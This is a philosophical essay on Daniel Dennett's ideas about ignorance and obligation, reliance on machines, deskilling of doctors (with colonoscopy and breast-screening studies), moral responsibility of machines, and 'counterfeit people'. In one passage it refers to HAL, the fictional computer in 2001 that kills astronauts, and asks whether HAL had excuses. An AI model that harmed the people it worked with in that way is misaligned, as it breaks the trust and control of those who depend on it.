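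In his example, Alya has read on a website that there is a jazz festival in the park. She wonders whether the date is wrong or the organisers have cancelled, finds photos of the festival that someone posted that day, and stops looking. It doesn't occur to her that somebody may have hacked the website. Rancourt thinks she has reasoned well, because she used evidence to answer every doubt she took seriously.

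For Rancourt, ignoring what isn't worth considering is a good trait that people can train in themselves, so ignorance can be a virtue here in a fuller sense than it was for Dennett's villager. A traveller should make a habit of wondering whether she has forgotten something before she leaves for the airport, because people often forget things and the mistake is hard to fix later. She shouldn't wonder whether an evil demon is deceiving her, since she could do nothing about it. Rancourt lists satisficing among the shortcuts that can work better than a more thorough search.

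However, to decide which doubts are worth ignoring, we have to compare the benefits and drawbacks of ignoring them, and Rancourt says we should take as many doubts as possible into account when we do. We would make this comparison in advance, when we form our habits, rather than each time we act. This is close to Mill's picture of sailors who go to sea with their almanac already calculated, to which Dennett objected that nobody has managed to do the calculation.

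## What is the danger in relying on machines we do not understand?

A sailor who uses the *Nautical Almanac* relies on astronomy he may not understand, usually without harm. In a note to the Tanner Lectures, Dennett wrote that "just about any idiot" could master practical navigation, and he considered this an advantage. The almanac does one narrow job very reliably, and sailors know what that job is. Dennett later warned about machines whose limits their users don't know.

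In the 1986 essay, Dennett complains that technology gives people too much to think about. This can lead to the problem he wrote about from 2015 onwards, that machines do people's thinking for them. Vanderheiden quotes a sentence (p. 144) in which Dennett says that information technology has "multiplied our opportunities to know" and that traditional ethics turns these opportunities into obligations. A program that can diagnose an illness is one such opportunity. A doctor who could use it to find out in a minute what is wrong with her patient can't easily excuse a wrong guess by saying that she preferred to work it out herself.

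### The duty to use the better tool

Dennett (2015) drew this conclusion about doctors in *The Singularity*, a short piece on machines that think for the website Edge. His example was Watson, an IBM system that had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and that the company was adapting for medicine. He wrote that if Watson turned out to be better than human experts at making diagnoses from the available data, it would be "morally obligatory" to use its results, whether or not it could think, and a doctor who defied it would be inviting a malpractice suit.

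A doctor has a duty to follow a machine only if it is more reliable than human doctors, and its maker's word is not enough to establish that. In the same essay, Dennett says that doctors were coming to depend on systems "provably more reliable than any human diagnostician", which was too generous to the systems of 2015. IBM's Watson disappointed many of the hospitals that tried it for cancer care, and the company sold much of its health business in 2022. Dennett had been more careful in 1986, when he complained about the inflated claims made for expert systems.

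Even a proven machine leaves open what the doctor should do when she disagrees with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she and a program disagree about 100 patients, and that the program is right about 80 of them and she is right about the other 20. If she always gives way, 80 patients get the right diagnosis. If she always insists, 20 do. But suppose she can often tell when the program has gone wrong, and she overrules it 25 times, correctly in 15 cases and mistakenly in 10. Then the number of correct diagnoses is

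80 + 15 − 10 = 85

So the best policy may be for the doctor to overrule the machine occasionally, even though it is a much better diagnostician than she is. This works only if she picks her cases well. If she overruled it 25 times at random, she would expect to be right in 5 and wrong in 20, and the total number of correct diagnoses would fall to 65. A court that treated every departure from the program as negligence would protect patients from doctors who overrule it at random, but would also deprive them of doctors who know when to overrule it.

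### Use it or lose it

The doctor can pick her cases well only if she has the skill that the program makes less necessary. Dennett called the process "insidious" because each step makes sense by itself. There is no good reason to do long sums on paper when a calculator is faster, or to memorise train timetables that are on a phone, and satellite navigation (GPS) keeps track of a driver's location better than she does. He thought no field was clearly exempt, and that law and even science done by hand might end up next to "artisanal pottery and hand-knitted sweaters".

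Dennett had no objection to handing drudgery over to machines, as long as people didn't delude themselves about the machines and kept up their own skills. The second condition is hard to meet, for a reason he doesn't spell out. Doctors stay in practice by working unaided, and if the machine is better than they are, every patient they practise on gets slightly worse care, even though the practice may benefit their future patients.

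In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett compares two kinds of machine that make people more powerful. A bulldozer lets a weak person move a hill but leaves them weak, while an exercise machine builds strength that lasts after they leave the gym. He hoped for more software that works like the exercise machine. A diagnostic program could do this by asking the doctor for her opinion first and then showing her what she had missed, though this would take more of her time.

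The 1986 passages on ignorance are about losing an excuse, so they don't quite anticipate the 2015 worry, which is that people are losing an ability. The villager who lost her excuse had become more capable, since she could now find things out and act on them. Both losses are caused by a technology that nobody can reasonably refuse, but someone could accept either argument and reject the other.

Medical writers have since worked out in more detail how skills might decline. *Ontological deskilling* (2026) surveys their accounts. In one family of these, doctors delegate a task, get fewer chances to repeat it and correct themselves, and gradually move from doing the work to supervising it. *Deskilling dilemma*, a commentary on medical training, focuses more on the risk that students never acquire the skill. Such doctors might do very well in "tightly defined, well-supported situations" but struggle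 with ambiguous or new cases, which are also the ones in which a program is most likely to need correcting.

Some tools do things that doctors could not do before. *When technology advances faster than competence*, an article on obstetrics, describes programs that estimate a woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, in the first three months. They combine her characteristics and blood pressure with an ultrasound measurement of blood flow and chemical markers from the placenta. Few obstetricians could ever have weighed all this precisely in their heads, so they have little skill to lose by leaving it to a program. The danger is more obvious with another kind of program the article mentions, which interprets recordings of the baby's heartbeat, because doctors have long learned to read these themselves.

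### Evidence that skills decline

GPS is the usual example of deskilling. *Rage against the authority machines*, a paper about machines that give moral advice, cites a study by Dahmani and Bohbot for the claim that constant GPS use leads to a loss of orientation abilities. That study, published in 2020, tested 50 regular drivers and found that those who had used GPS more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. The researchers could retest only 13 of them three years later, and in this group heavier use went with a steeper decline. This is some evidence for Dennett's claim, but 13 people are too few to settle it.

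The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) reports on four centres in Poland that introduced a program for spotting growths at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined at random whether the doctor had the program's help. The researchers could therefore compare unaided examinations from the three months before the program arrived with unaided ones from the three months after.

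Before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This looks a lot like what Dennett predicted, but the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never got the program. Anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The centres did many more examinations in the second period, 1,382 including the 734 done with the program, so the doctors may have been more rushed. With the program, they found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had managed without it a few months earlier. Unless the program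 was making them worse while they used it, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. She might just have got used to waiting for the program to point things out, a habit that might be easy to reverse.

We have to weigh this against what patients gain. Hernström and colleagues reported a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to one in which a program first rated the risk, after which one radiologist read most of the scans and two read those with the highest risk. Radiologists using the program found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual procedure, with nearly the same rate of false alarms and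 44 per cent fewer readings.

The Swedish trial measured how well radiologists did with a program, and the Polish study measured how well doctors did without one after getting used to it. Both results could be right. If so, hospitals have a strong reason to introduce such programs, and also a reason to check periodically how their staff perform unaided. The evidence that the programs help is much stronger, because it comes from a large randomised trial.

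Dennett also warned that people had become so dependent on the internet that, if it crashed, "we could destroy society in a few days". He gave no evidence for this, and an outage in July 2024 that partly tested the claim was less severe. A faulty security update disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, but most of these services recovered within days, partly because the internet still worked and staff remembered how to do some things on paper.

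### Who answers for the result?

In 1981 a robotic arm at a Kawasaki factory in Japan crushed a repairman who had not shut it down properly. Dennett (1996) begins *Did HAL Commit Murder?* with this accident and asks why a Philadelphia newspaper reported it, when machines kill workers somewhere every day. He answers that readers imagined a robot might have a mind, and so might be guilty of murder.

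Dennett took the possibility seriously. In February 1996, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the first game of a match. Dennett argued that Deep Blue deserved the credit rather than its chief designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, who hadn't found the winning moves and wouldn't have dared to play some of them. We might congratulate Hsu, but only as we might congratulate Kasparov's teachers when Kasparov wins.

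Dennett denied that Deep Blue could be fully responsible for anything. He thought a fully responsible agent needs beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires, so that it can notice and change bad habits of thought. Deep Blue couldn't examine or criticise the settings that guided its search. HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, apparently could, so Dennett was willing to ask whether HAL had one of the excuses we accept from people, such as insanity or brainwashing.

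Dennett thought the weakest point in the story was the claim that HAL was incapable of error. However powerful the computer, a program that has to act in time must cut its search short and will sometimes miss something, so its users shouldn't expect it to be infallible. This is the argument of *The Moral First Aid Manual* applied to a machine.

By 2019 Dennett wanted to keep machines from reaching HAL's position. In *What Can We Do?*, his chapter in the collection *Possible Minds*, he accepted that conscious artificial agents were possible in principle but said that we don't need any, because there are already plenty of conscious people. We need intelligent tools, he argued, which have no rights and no feelings to hurt. He also doubted that an artificial colleague could make a credible promise. People keep their promises partly because they have something to lose, but a robot that its owners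 can copy and restore is, like Superman, too invulnerable for a penalty to matter much.

If machines are tools, the people who use them are responsible for what happens. Dennett suggested that operators of powerful systems should need a licence and insurance, as in other dangerous occupations. To qualify, they would have to pass a kind of reversed Turing test. In the original test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by questioning both. In Dennett's version, the judge is the one being tested, and she gets her licence only if she can find the system's gaps and weaknesses.

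This would put our doctor in an awkward position, because in 2015 she risked a lawsuit if she overruled the machine, and now she may be liable if she trusts it and it is wrong. Dennett could say that she is to blame only if she relies on it for something outside its known competence, or overrules it within that competence for no good reason. That seems fair, but somebody has to find out what the machine can do reliably, and she can't do this alone in her surgery. As with Vanderheiden's chemical firms, much of the burden would have to fall on the makers, who can run the tests but have a motive not to. Dennett hoped that liability and pressure from insurers would make them look for the flaws.

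The fellowship lottery is the closest parallel in Dennett's 1986 work to a doctor accepting a diagnosis she can't check, because both the department and the doctor have to answer for something they didn't control. But the department understands its lottery perfectly and can calculate the odds of a good result, while the doctor often has to rely on someone else for the odds.

### Counterfeit people

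Dennett's last major warning appeared in *The Atlantic* in May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT and less than a year before his death. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, he wrote that anyone could now use AI to make fake people who pass for real online, and he called them the most dangerous artefacts in human history. Societies have long punished counterfeiting money severely because it destroys the trust that trade depends on. Dennett thought counterfeit people would destroy a more basic trust. If citizens can't tell whether they are talking to a person, whoever controls the fakes can direct their attention and play on their fears. This threatens democracy, which needs voters who have not been systematically misled.

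Dennett wanted governments to outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them on, with severe penalties. As a model for enforcement, he pointed to the pattern of small rings on many banknotes, which photocopiers detect and which blocks copying. AI companies could put a similar mark in everything their systems produce, and phones and computers could alert users when they detect it.

The comparison with money is weak because central banks willingly mark genuine notes, whereas Dennett's mark would have to go on the fakes, and a swindler has good reason to use a system that leaves it out. A law could still make honest companies label their products. This would help people who are merely confused, but it would do less against the deliberate fraud that worried him most. Nor is every humanlike program a counterfeit, since someone who knows she is chatting with a program has not been deceived.

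Part of this worry predates 2023. In the 2015 essay, Dennett recalled Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's early program that imitated a psychotherapist with a few simple tricks, and said that people always tend to credit machines with more understanding than the machines have. Those users fool themselves and are harmed by trusting the machine with tasks it can't do, whereas victims of counterfeit people are deceived by somebody else and are harmed more when the machine is better at its task.

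The 1986 essay does not consider counterfeit people. Its thousand cries for help are too many to answer, but Dennett takes for granted that each comes from someone in need. A person today may also have to find out whether anyone is really in need before she can act. This gives her a new excuse for not acting, since she can always say she thought the appeal was fake. In the Tanner Lectures, Dennett did describe people competing for our attention like advertisers, and counterfeit people would be very effective competitors. But calling that description a prediction would credit him with more foresight than the text supports.

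### Machines that are no longer clueless

Dennett ended the 2015 essay by saying that the real danger was "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence", not machines more intelligent than we are. He compared the Singularity, the supposed moment when AI surpasses its creators and takes over, to an urban legend. By late 2026, AI systems had solved major open problems in mathematics, including some that specialists had worked on for decades, so "clueless" no longer describes them well.

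Dennett might have replied that such machines still don't understand what they are doing. A main idea of his *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* is that competence doesn't require comprehension, as when termites build elaborate mounds with no plan in mind. But if a machine can prove a deep theorem without comprehension, we can infer very little about its limits from its lack of comprehension. Dennett's reassurance that superhuman machines were a distraction depended on a link between competence and comprehension, so the reassurance looks much weaker now.

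Most of his other worries apply even to capable machines. He said the disaster he had in mind required no further breakthroughs. People can still give authority beyond its competence to a system that is brilliant at one thing and unreliable at another, and they may be more tempted to do so after seeing it succeed. The danger depends a good deal on whether they can check the result. A proof-checking program can verify a long proof line by line, so mathematicians can rely on the proof without trusting the system that found it. Nobody can check a colonoscopy that way, so if the doctor and the program both miss a growth, the doctor may not find out for years.

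As programs improve, doctors have a stronger duty to use them and so get less practice, but the programs also make fewer mistakes for doctors to catch. If a program were right in 99 of 100 disagreements with a doctor, overruling it would nearly always do harm, and the doctor's skill would be useful mainly if the program broke down. It might then be reasonable to let most doctors lose that skill, much as many sailors stopped practising navigation by the stars once they had GPS.

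*Rage against the authority machines* gives a reason for treating moral skills differently. Reading a map is valuable only because it gets people where they are going, so little is lost if a device does it for them. The paper follows the philosopher Shannon Vallor in holding that moral skills are also valuable in themselves, because people develop good character by exercising them. Suppose a woman asks a machine to sort the thousand cries for help and tell her which to answer. It could read all of them, which she can't, and Dennett's argument from opportunities to obligations suggests that she ought to let it. But the machine would need some way of ranking them, and she couldn't check the ranking with a proof-checker or a later test result. She would have to judge it herself, and she would be worse at that if she had always left the choice to the machine.
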